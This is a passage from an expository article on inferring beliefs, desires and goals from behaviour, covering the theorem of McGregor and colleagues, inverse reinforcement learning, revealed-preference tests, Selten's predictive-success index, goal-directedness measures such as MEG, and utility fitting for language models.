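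The theorem is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some attributed environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never leaves an action to chance. To prove that every deterministic policy qualifies, McGregor and colleagues build an environment around the policy. As long as the system does exactly what the policy prescribes, the environment gives a random sensor reading at each step and has a 3/4 chance of signalling success. After any other action, success can never occur again.

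The probability that a system following the policy has not succeeded after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that deviates in its first action gets only one chance of success and fails with probability 1/4, while one that first deviates in its third action gets three chances and fails with probability 1/64. If a system would deviate only after certain sensor readings, its probability of failure is smaller still, but never zero, because every sequence of readings is possible. Every other policy is therefore worse, even if only slightly.

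The spinning robot's behaviour looks rational if we attribute to it the belief that spinning three times and hitting the wall keeps its goal achievable, and that any other movement would put the goal permanently out of reach. Given that belief, no other action would have been as rational.

A random policy can't be the only best policy, because it is a mixture of other policies. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between two routes, its chance of success is the average of its chances on each route. At least one route is as good as that average, so tossing a coin can tie for best but can't beat both routes. The absent-minded driver is an exception because a driver with no memory can't follow the policies that would do as well.

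McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". An observer cannot identify agents by testing for some special kind of behaviour, because a robot that always turns left passes as easily as one that finds its dock. Random policies also pass if the observer requires only that a policy be optimal, not uniquely optimal, because every policy is equally good in an environment where success never occurs.

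Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns doesn't solve the problem. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule but, unusually, the system always assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a system has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success, and a 0.1 chance that it hasn't, in which case it needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success adds no value. The spinning robot's beliefs can be updated in this way too, since after each movement, according to those beliefs, only the movement it actually makes next leaves it a chance of success.

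McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions are rarely if ever a fruitful way to explain a real agent, but their framework doesn't yet rank one attribution above another. The attributions also can't predict anything the observer didn't already know, because the observer has to know what the policy does in every situation before constructing the environment.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

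Machine learning researchers face a smaller version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer what people want from their behaviour, often to train a robot to behave the same way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward is a number assigned to taking a given action in a given state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Researchers usually treat the environment as known, so they only have to infer the rewards.

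Even then, many rewards fit the observed behaviour. If the reward is the same whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including the one the researcher observed. Ng and Russell called this multiplicity of fitting rewards "degeneracy", and suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed policy beat the others by as much as possible. Suppose the vacuum cleaner takes the direct route, which is worth 8, and an observer uses this method to find its utility for slow docking. The direct route's lead over the long way is greatest if slow docking is worth 0, so the observer would conclude that the robot minds docking slowly as much as being stranded, though there is no reason to believe this.

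Noisy behaviour contains more information. Under the softmax rule, a constant reward would fit only a system that chose completely at random. But this still doesn't settle the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 for economists' models of choice over time. Even if the observer knows how the environment works and how much the system discounts the future, behaviour leaves open a "potential", a number for each state that can shift reward from one moment to another without changing any choice. Both of these attributions fit the vacuum cleaner:

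| Reward for | Robot that wants to dock | Robot that likes setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Setting off along the direct route | 0 | 8 |
| Setting off along the long way | 0 | 7 |
| Quick docking | 10 | 0 |
| Slow docking | 7 | 0 |
| Being stranded | 0 | 0 |

When their credence that the door is open is 0.8, both robots value the direct route at 8 and the long way at 7, so they have the same probability of taking the direct route, even under softmax. If the credence falls to 0.6, the robot that wants to dock values the direct route at only 6 and favours the long way, while the robot that likes setting off still favours the direct route. An observer who had watched one of the robots only at a credence of 0.8 couldn't predict which route it would favour at 0.6.

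*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for more general settings, including those with continuous quantities such as position and speed. In these settings, behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for anything with zero probability.

The observer can also distinguish the two robots by watching them at a credence of 0.6. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this and other solutions. Behaviour alone can't identify rewards, beliefs and discounting together, but researchers can narrow them down if they know some of the rewards, estimate the beliefs separately, or observe the same people in varied environments. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations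 improved route quality by 16–24%. The road network had already determined what a traveller could do and where each turn would lead.

When a softmax system's level of noise is unknown, its behaviour alone can't fix the scale of its rewards. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that an observer who fixes the overall size of the reward parameters can recover both the rewards and the noise, provided that the players' behaviour gives enough independent equations to determine every parameter and that the players aren't choosing uniformly at random. If the observer fixes the wrong size, the estimates still give the correct relative importance of the parameters. In simulations, this held for assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The result also relies on a more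 substantial assumption, which is that the players follow a softmax rule.

### When the choice rule is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns any reward into a policy and so includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. An observer therefore can't use behaviour to rule out any reward without assuming something about the planner.

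Preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the combination, and show that some absurd combinations are close to the simplest possible. An observer who knows a robot's whole policy could say that the robot gets a reward of 0 for everything and follows the policy anyway. The observer could also say that the robot maximises a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, or that it minimises a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Each of these combinations takes hardly more code than the policy itself, and no combination that produces the policy can be much shorter than the policy.

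Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's utilities are −10 for quick docking, −7 for slow docking and 0 for being stranded, and that it chooses the action with the lowest expected utility. The direct route scores −8 and the long way −7, so it takes the direct route, as before. This robot prefers being stranded but always chooses the worst action by its own preferences. Describing it takes only slightly more code than describing the ordinary robot, and the two would behave identically in every flat, so watching them in new environments wouldn't tell them apart.

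The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, but admit that nobody has settled what counts as one. They also conjecture that the combination most people would accept for a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate account of someone's irrationality would have to include many details. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

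These results matter more to someone who wants to help a system than to someone who wants to predict it. An owner who wants to help the robot should open the hall door if they think the robot wants to dock, but shut it if they think the robot wants to be stranded. The results matter less for prediction because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, which leaves nothing to predict. An owner who has seen only a few weeks of behaviour does benefit from a simple explanation. Three utilities and a choice rule, unlike a list of past choices, let the owner predict what the robot will do at credences it has never had before. The owner can make these predictions without knowing whether the robot maximises the utilities or minimises their opposites.

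### Simon and Arrow on auxiliary assumptions

Economists and political scientists had already argued about how much rationality predicts. Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, claims that predictions from rational choice models come mainly from auxiliary assumptions about people's goals and beliefs. One example is Duverger's law, that elections won by whoever gets the most votes tend to produce two main parties. The usual explanation is that rational voters choose between the two leading candidates because they don't want to waste their votes on someone who can't win.

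Simon lists what this explanation assumes about a voter. The voter wants to help elect the best possible candidate, believes a single vote might decide the election, is confident about which two candidates are ahead, and sees little value in publicly supporting a favourite who will lose. A rational person could fail to meet any one of these conditions. Someone who votes to express a preference may support the third candidate, and someone who thinks one vote makes no difference may stay at home. If we know only that voters are rational, we can't predict which of these they will do.

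Simon finds the same pattern in theories of booms and recessions. In Keynes's theory, workers mistake a rise in their money wages for a rise in what those wages will buy. In Robert Lucas's theory, businesses mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own industry's prices. In both theories, the business cycle comes from a particular mistake, not from the assumption that people are otherwise rational. Simon complains that economists often choose such assumptions because they sound plausible, then test them only as part of a whole model. If the model fits, we still don't know whether the assumption about the mistake was right.

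Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, wrote that utility maximisation "supplies only a small part of the premises in economic reasoning". Arrow (1986), in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, agreed that rationality is a weak hypothesis by itself and pointed out how much standard theory adds to it. In the most complete version of the theory, people can buy and sell every future good today, so they know all the prices. Many of these markets don't exist, so people need a model to predict future prices, which is far more demanding than choosing well when the prices are known.

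Simon slightly understates what rationality contributes to a prediction. His assumptions about voters' goals and beliefs don't predict a vote either until someone adds a choice rule. He also concedes that natural scientists get only "a little mileage from their general laws" and must add many facts. Newton's laws don't predict where a planet will go until someone specifies the forces on it, but they are still useful because they also apply to cannonballs.

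The best defence of the rationality assumption may be that it was never meant to predict anything on its own. *The Weak Rationality Principle in Economics* treats it as a heuristic rule for doing social science, not as an empirical statement. When behaviour changes, researchers who follow the rule look first for a change in people's circumstances or information. The rule is a good one if the goals they attribute to people in one situation also predict behaviour in others.

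Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data provide little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated how they would respond to other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past purchases could not have produced this forecast, which is reliable only if people's preferences would stay the same when the tax changed.

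### Two purchases that conflict

Fixing even a few parts of an attribution can make it refutable. Blume and Easley (2007) remark in *Rationality* that no two economists share a definition of the term. But many would accept a modest definition under which a rational shopper has a stable utility for each combination of goods, prefers more to less, and buys the best combination they can afford. An observer can test whether a shopper fits this definition without knowing any of the utilities.

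Suppose a buyer has 4 dollars to spend on two goods. On the first day, the first good costs 1 dollar and the second costs 2, and the buyer buys two units of the second. The next day the prices are swapped, and the buyer spends another 4 dollars on two units of the first.

| | Price of first good | Price of second good | Bought | Also affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 2 | Two of the second | Two of the first and one of the second |
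| Day 2 | 2 | 1 | Two of the first | One of the first and two of the second |

On day 1, the buyer could have had two units of the first good and one of the second, but chose two of the second instead, so these were worth at least as much to the buyer. Since more is better, two units of the second good are therefore worth strictly more than two of the first alone. On day 2, the same reasoning shows that two units of the first good are worth strictly more than two of the second. No stable utility that rises with quantity can satisfy both conditions.

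The test needs both assumptions about utility. If the buyer didn't care about having more, every combination could have the same utility, and then any purchase would be rational. If utility could depend on prices, the conflict would also disappear, because the buyer chose the more expensive good both times and may like expensive things. This is another case of redescribing the outcomes, since "two units of the first good" becomes "two units of the first good while it is the more expensive one".

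Whether this redescription is legitimate depends on how specific it is. If the observer allows utility to depend on prices in any way, no purchase at new prices could refute the attribution. But saying that the buyer mainly wants as many units as possible of whichever good is more expensive does predict the next purchase. At prices of 4 for the first good and 1 for the second, the buyer should take one unit of the first, and the observer is wrong if the buyer takes four units of the second instead.

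Passing the test is weak evidence that a buyer is rational. The two purchases conflict only if the buyer spends less than a third of the money on that day's cheaper good both times, so one of Becker's consumers, who choose at random, would pass eight times out of nine.

### Ruling attributions out

The simplest remedy is to fix the attribution before seeing the behaviour. This blocks the trick behind the theorem, because an observer who hasn't seen the robot spin three times and hit the wall is unlikely to guess that it believes it must do so. The observer also has to state which attribution is being tested, because otherwise they could make many guesses in advance and report only the one that worked. When a prediction fails, fixing the attribution beforehand doesn't show which part of it was wrong.

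An attribution that must stay the same across situations can be refuted even if one part of it is unknown. Suppose an observer knows that the robot's credence in an open door was 0.6 on Monday, 0.75 on Tuesday and 0.9 on Wednesday, but doesn't know the utility of slow docking. All eight possible sequences of routes are rational if that utility can change every day, but only four are if it has to stay the same, because a robot that takes the direct route at one credence must also take it at any higher one. A robot that took the direct route on Monday and the long way on Tuesday would refute the attribution, since slow docking would have to be worth both less than 6 and more than 7.5.

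The observer has to judge what should stay constant. If the direct route is noisy and the robot ran at night on Tuesday, quick docking may have been worth less to it that day. The observer can add this to the attribution, but should then expect the robot to avoid the direct route on other nights too. Armstrong and Mindermann found that constancy still can't distinguish a robot that maximises its utilities from one that minimises their opposites, however many situations the observer compares.

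Simon's remedy was to collect independent evidence about what people want, what they know and how they decide. For a robot, much of this evidence comes from its design. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, show how a machine's internal workings limit the beliefs an observer can attribute to it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system can't see the whole state of the world.) The observer assigns a belief to each internal state. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one Bayes' rule gives. The machine's actions must also be optimal given its beliefs and goal.

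In Biehl and Virgo's framework, a vacuum cleaner with only two internal states can have at most two credences about the hall door. An observer can't attribute to it a credence that varies with how many of its last ten trips found the door open, because that count has eleven possible values. McGregor and colleagues look only at behaviour from outside, so their framework has no such limit. The beliefs in Biehl and Virgo's framework can still be false, because they have to fit the machine and not its surroundings. Their framework also requires exact Bayesian updating, which few real machines perform. An observer who knows the machine well enough to apply the framework may also be able to predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

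Evidence about needs is less exact, as Brown's spiders showed, but it can still rule out many possible desires. A mouse that needs food probably doesn't want to avoid cheese for its own sake. This evidence works best when the observer collects it separately, for example by finding out how long the mouse has gone without eating rather than watching how fast it runs to the cheese.

Philosophers have offered principles of charity for cases that such evidence can't settle. Davidson held that an interpreter must treat people as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. David Lewis asked interpreters to attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given a person's life history. Both principles rule out attributing to the spinning robot the belief that any other movement would end its hopes for ever, because nothing in its experience supports that belief.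 Lewis's principle also counts against attributing to a robot the desire to be stranded.

Charity gives the observer a starting point before seeing any behaviour, which the theorem of McGregor and colleagues does not. But charity is no more precise than Dennett's rule about the beliefs and desires a system ought to have. Saying that slow docking is worth 7 to the robot is as charitable as saying it is worth 9, though the two values predict different routes. Charity can also mislead when a system really is odd, like the robot whose programming fault made it ignore the chance of a blocked door.

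Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about one another's desires and mistakes and could not have learned to do so from behaviour alone. They also cite evidence that the agreement is incomplete. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a 1974 study people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. People acquired whatever assumptions they share by dealing with other people, so those assumptions may be a poor guide to the behaviour of a machine such as a vacuum cleaner.

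Limiting complexity helps rule out attributions that just list past behaviour. If the robot's movements over a month follow no simple pattern, the belief that it must make exactly those movements takes as long to write down as the movements themselves, so an observer who allows only short attributions will reject it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may explain why some attributions are better than others, though they have only begun to study it. But a limit on length doesn't exclude every trivial attribution. An observer could attribute to a robot that always turns left the very simple belief that it must turn left or lose all hope. This attribution predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly, but so does "it always turns left", which doesn't mention beliefs or desires.

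## Measuring how well a fully specified attribution predicts

An attribution that allows almost any behaviour is rarely wrong. An observer who expects the robot vacuum cleaner to check the hall door, take the direct route or go the long way round will be right whichever it does, but one who expects it to check the door will sometimes be wrong. Counting only correct predictions would favour the vaguer observer, so a useful measure must also give credit for the behaviour a prediction rules out.

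### Selten's index

The economist Reinhard Selten subtracts the share of possible behaviour that a theory allows from the share of its predictions that come true:

m = r − a

The hit rate *r* is the proportion of correct predictions. The area *a* is the proportion of all possible outcomes that the theory predicts. Selten and Krischker introduced the index in 1983 to compare theories of how players in experiments form coalitions.

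Suppose three observers watch the robot choose among its three actions on many evenings:

| Prediction | Hit rate | Area | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Check first or direct route | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Any of the three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Naming one action at random would also score 0 on average, because the guess would be right a third of the time.

Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, compares *r* − *a* with two alternatives, *r*/*a* and (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), by which predictions score best under each. Adding an action to a prediction raises the hit rate by that action's frequency and the area by a third. Under *r* − *a*, the best prediction therefore includes every action that the robot takes more than a third of the time. If it checks on 50% of evenings, takes the direct route on 40% and goes the long way on 10%, the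 best prediction is "check first or direct route", which scores 0.23. Under *r*/*a*, the best prediction would name only the most common action, and under (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) it would always rule out only the rarest. Selten proved that *r* − *a* is the only index, apart from changes of scale, that satisfies a set of plausible axioms. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, point out that different axioms would produce a different formula.

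The index depends on how the observer lists the actions. If the observer splits the direct route into "follow the left wall" and "follow the right wall", "check first" covers a quarter of the list instead of a third, and its score rises from 0.47 to 0.55 even though the robot behaves the same. Scores for two attributions are therefore comparable only if they use the same list.

### Tests on household spending

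Economists use Selten's index to interpret tests of whether any stable utility could explain a set of purchases, like the test on the buyer with 4 dollars. The usual test is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a shopper's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that the shopper likes basket A at least as much as basket B, then the shopper must never buy B when A would have cost less.

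Crawford and De Rock point out that the pass rate can mislead because, if nearly every possible purchase is consistent with the theory, shoppers who pass "could hardly have done otherwise". Economists usually estimate the area as the share of Becker's random consumers who would pass. For the buyer with 4 dollars, that share was eight in nine, or 0.89. If 95 out of 100 real buyers passed, the index would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80 passed, it would be negative, meaning the theory would do worse than a random guess.

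Beatty and Crawford brought the index to this field in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011). They asked whether a pass is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They applied the index to a large panel survey of Spanish consumers, as their 2010 working paper describes, and concluded that it can lead economists "radically to reassess" how well the theory performs.

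A low pass rate can mislead in the opposite direction. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses 494 households' grocery purchases over 26 weeks, covering 375 goods. Only 98 households, about 20%, passed. With so many purchases to compare, a random shopper might almost never pass, which would put the index close to 0.20, well above the 0.06 in the easier test. The failures were fairly small. A trader could exploit a household's inconsistent choices by repeatedly selling it baskets it preferred and buying back the others, extracting some of the money it spent. For the households that failed, the median inconsistency was worth about 6% of that spending on average.

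GARP is strict because a single violation makes a whole record of choices fail. *Testing for Rationality* (Dean, 2015) describes several more lenient measures, such as the largest number of choices that are consistent with one another. An observer can subtract the average score of random choosers from this number too. Dean notes that choosing uniformly at random may be a poor benchmark. Few real shoppers would spend half their money on salt, so scoring higher than a random chooser who might do so shows little. Crawford and De Rock report that Andreoni and colleagues instead draw the random choices from those that people actually made.

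Boccardi (2015), in *Performance Analysis of Axiomatic Models*, also objects that Beatty and Crawford's measure ignores how a shopper's own choices affect the difficulty of the test. If the buyer with 4 dollars spends it all on the more expensive good on day 1, a random purchase on day 2 has a one-in-three chance of conflicting with that choice. A buyer who divides the money equally on day 1 can't fail, because the basket bought that day would cost 5 dollars on day 2. Passing should therefore count for something in the first case and nothing in the second, but an index with a fixed area of 0.89 gives both buyers a score of 0.11 for passing. Boccardi's alternative uses past choices to forecast the next one, allowing for errors, and measures how narrow the forecast is, which is closer to what someone predicting a robot wants to know.

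### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's index treats a prediction as simply right or wrong, but many theories predict an amount, such as the price someone would accept for a lottery ticket, and can be nearly right. The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues developed two measures that take the size of the error into account. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives the formula for completeness, which amounts to:

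Completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a simple rule that doesn't use the theory. The lowest possible error is that of the best rule using the same information as the attribution, and it is usually above zero because behaviour varies for reasons the observer can't see. Suppose that always predicting the robot's most common route is wrong on 40% of evenings, an attribution of beliefs and desires is wrong on 16%, and the best rule based on the robot's credence is wrong on 10%. The attribution's completeness is (40 − 16)/(40 − 10) = 0.8, which means it achieves 80% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

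*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) warns that the figure depends on the information and the data set. If the observer also recorded whether it was night, when the robot avoids the noisy floor, the best possible rule might be wrong on only 4% of evenings. The attribution would then be only two thirds complete, though its predictions hadn't changed.

A theory can be complete just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly a theory fits artificial data. The researcher generates many artificial patterns of behaviour, fits the theory to each one as closely as possible, and compares the remaining error with the baseline's. A theory that fits almost every artificial pattern is not restrictive.

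The three days on which the robot's credence that the door is open is known (0.6 on Monday, 0.75 on Tuesday and 0.9 on Wednesday) can illustrate restrictiveness. The robot takes one of two routes each day, so there are eight possible sequences. The baseline always predicts the long way and gets an average of 1.5 days wrong across the eight sequences. A theory's restrictiveness is the average number of days it gets wrong, divided by 1.5.

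| Theory | Sequences allowed | Area | Average days wrong | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility, slow docking worth 7 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Maximises expected utility, slow docking worth any constant amount | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Takes the direct route at most once | 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.42 |
| Maximises expected utility, slow docking worth a different amount each day | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

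Fixing the utility of slow docking at 7 makes the theory as restrictive as the baseline, which also predicts a single sequence.

The two theories in the middle allow the same number of sequences, so they have the same area in Selten's index. Restrictiveness distinguishes them because a robot that takes the direct route on all three days differs on at least two days from every sequence that "at most once" allows. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Selten's measure, using an example of two models that each allow half of all possible patterns, although only one captures a clear regularity.

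These measures help compare expected utility with its rivals. The risk-weighted rule can use r(p) = pᵏ, where *k* is the robot's caution and *k* = 1 gives expected utility. With slow docking fixed at 7 and *k* free, the robot takes the direct route when its credence is above 0.7^(1/k). Varying *k* can put this threshold anywhere, so the theory allows the same four sequences as the theory with a free utility. Its restrictiveness falls from 1 to 0.33. The extra parameter can only improve the fit, so a better fit alone is no reason to prefer the risk-weighted rule.

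Prospect theory also contains expected utility as a special case if both use the same family of utility functions. It can therefore never be less complete than expected utility on the same data, or more restrictive. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that a popular version of prospect theory is highly complete in predicting the sure amount of money that people consider as good as a lottery with two prizes. It also finds that more complete models tend to be less restrictive. Machine learning algorithms, for example, are usually highly complete because they are so flexible.

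A comparison also needs choices on which the theories disagree. For example, at a credence of 0.8, a robot that maximises expected utility and one with r(p) = p² would both check the door if they could, so disabling the check would distinguish them. *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* ranks theories of risky choice using questions selected because the theories' predictions differ.

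Researchers calculate completeness using the parameters that fit best, which they choose after seeing the data, so it can overstate how well a theory predicts behaviour in advance. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that instead averages the error over a probability distribution on the theory's predictions. Suppose an observer thinks slow docking is equally likely to be worth 7 or 9 to the robot. If predictions based on 7 are wrong on 16% of evenings and those based on 9 on 34%, the average error is 25%, and completeness falls from 0.8 to (40 − 25)/(40 − 10) = 0.5. The two versions agree when the observer commits to a single value and that value turns out to fit best.

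### Agent or device?

An observer may also want to know whether attributing goals predicts a system better than a description without goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An agent, in their sense, acts to achieve a goal, while a device responds to its present input by a fixed rule. They start by giving the two descriptions equal probability and then apply Bayes' rule:

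P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

This calculation required fixing nearly everything in advance. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent knows the map and wants to reach one particular balloon, with each balloon equally likely to be the goal. Reaching it is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and every value of ε is equally likely beforehand. A device responds only to the cell in front of it and its last move. There are 24 combinations of these, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules that assign one of four moves to each combination. Devices can also make random errors.

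When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description gave its path a probability about 940 times higher than the device description did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description gave the higher probability, by a factor of more than 200 million. Even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, the agent description gave its path a probability nearly 100,000 times higher, because a device would have been unlikely to reach the balloon at all.

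The result can depend on one assumption about goals. In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the device description predicts this path much better. If an agent may occasionally change its goal, the agent description predicts it better by a factor of several hundred trillion. In one trial the triangle followed the walls, and the device description predicted its path far better. But "stay close to the wall" was not among the four goals, so we can conclude only that the triangle wasn't pursuing a balloon.

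The comparison also favours one description even when both predict badly. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. The device description's error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, was 141.6, against 144.1 for the agent description. Both did worse than giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter at every step, which would have had an error of 138.6.

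Biehl and Virgo's test of a machine's internal states makes no such comparison between descriptions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random choice as the comparison. Their measure is how much better a utility function predicts a system's decisions than assuming that every action is equally likely. They assume as little as possible about how competent the system is at pursuing the utility, which for a single decision leads to the softmax rule. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is then:

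MEG = max over β of [average log Pr(a)] − log(1/n)

Here *Pr(a)* is the softmax probability of the action the system takes, and *n* is the number of actions. The observer picks the β that predicts best.

In the main example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best softmax model also predicts 80%, and its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference between the two, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

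Because the observer refits β each time, doubling the utilities doesn't change the score. The refitted β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They suggest giving the score a minus sign when β is negative if an observer wants to tell the two mice apart.

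Both this test and the one in *Agents and Devices* need a full decision problem:

| | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Four moves on a grid | The values that the decision can take |
| Effects of actions | A map that the agent knows | An environment in which the observer can try out other policies |
| Utilities | 1 for reaching one of four balloons | One utility function, or a class of them over chosen variables |
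| Choice rule | A best move, with occasional errors | Softmax, with the best-fitting β |
| Alternative | A device with a fixed rule | Random choice |

The robot's MEG can change greatly with the options the observer lists. Suppose the robot always takes the direct route. If the observer lists two routes, worth 8 and 7, the robot always takes the better one and its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two options. If the observer adds checking the door, worth 8.9, the direct route becomes second best. Softmax can't make the middle option the most likely for any β, so it predicts the robot's choice barely better than random guessing, and the MEG falls to about 0.001.

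MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid in which a system tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 on the measure when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long. The longer goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal.

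In another test, the system usually made the best move but sometimes moved at random. When 10% of its moves were random, the true utilities scored only 2.4. This is probably because softmax makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, while this system was as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else. When the researchers used a neural network to find whatever utilities best predicted the system, the score rose to 26.1. A score of 26.1 is therefore not evidence that the system has the goal its designers rewarded.

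If the utilities can depend on the actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, in line with the theorem of McGregor and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which outcomes the utility may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But if the observer overlooks the system's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low.

The measure also covers only the situations the system usually encounters. A robot that follows the walls might reach its dock every evening and look strongly goal-directed. If someone moved the dock into the middle of the room, the robot would drive past it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing a system after such changes could separate its true goals from those that happen to fit, but they leave this for later work.

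*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical objections to MEG and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The robot's scores of 0.69 and 0.001 for the same behaviour support this conclusion. The conclusion matters less if we only want predictions, because once an observer has specified the actions, utilities and environment, anyone can check how well they predict. Two observers who specify them differently can test both versions on the robot's next hundred trips.

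### Predicting what observers think

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, gave Orseau and colleagues the idea that agents change their goals. Participants watched an animated figure move around a simple maze and judged which of several marked places it was trying to reach. The psychologists compared these judgements with the output of a fully specified planner. They assumed that each movement carried a penalty and that the figure usually, but not always, made the better moves, as under softmax. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the figure's probable goal from its moves.

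An experiment like this tests a theory about the people watching the figure, not about the figure itself. The experimenters drew the figure's path, so the figure had no goal that people could correctly identify. If people's judgements match the planner's output, we learn that people interpret movement roughly as if they expected efficient planning.

A model can correctly predict what people think about an agent without correctly predicting what the agent does, and vice versa. People who see the wall-following robot arrive at its dock every evening will probably say that it was trying to get there, and a model of inverse planning would predict their answer. It would also predict that they expect the robot to turn towards the dock after someone moves it. Both predictions could be correct even though the robot keeps following the wall. An observer who had read the robot's program could predict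 its movements perfectly without knowing what its owners think it wants.

Inverse planning suits Datteri's questions about what people expect of robots because those questions concern people's judgements. Unlike the InStance questionnaire, it requires the researcher to state which actions people think the robot can take, what cost they assign to each, and how reliably they expect the robot to choose well.

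### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also begun to attribute utilities to large language models, which are programs trained to produce text. They can put thousands of preference questions to a model, so collecting choices is much easier than it was with students and dice in 1954.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave a now outdated version of OpenAI's GPT the kind of budget test that economists give to people. GPT and human participants divided money between options in four areas, and the researchers calculated an average Selten score for each:

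| Area | GPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.279 | 0.262 |
| Time | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| Sharing with others | 0.275 | 0.247 |
| Food | 0.281 | 0.244 |

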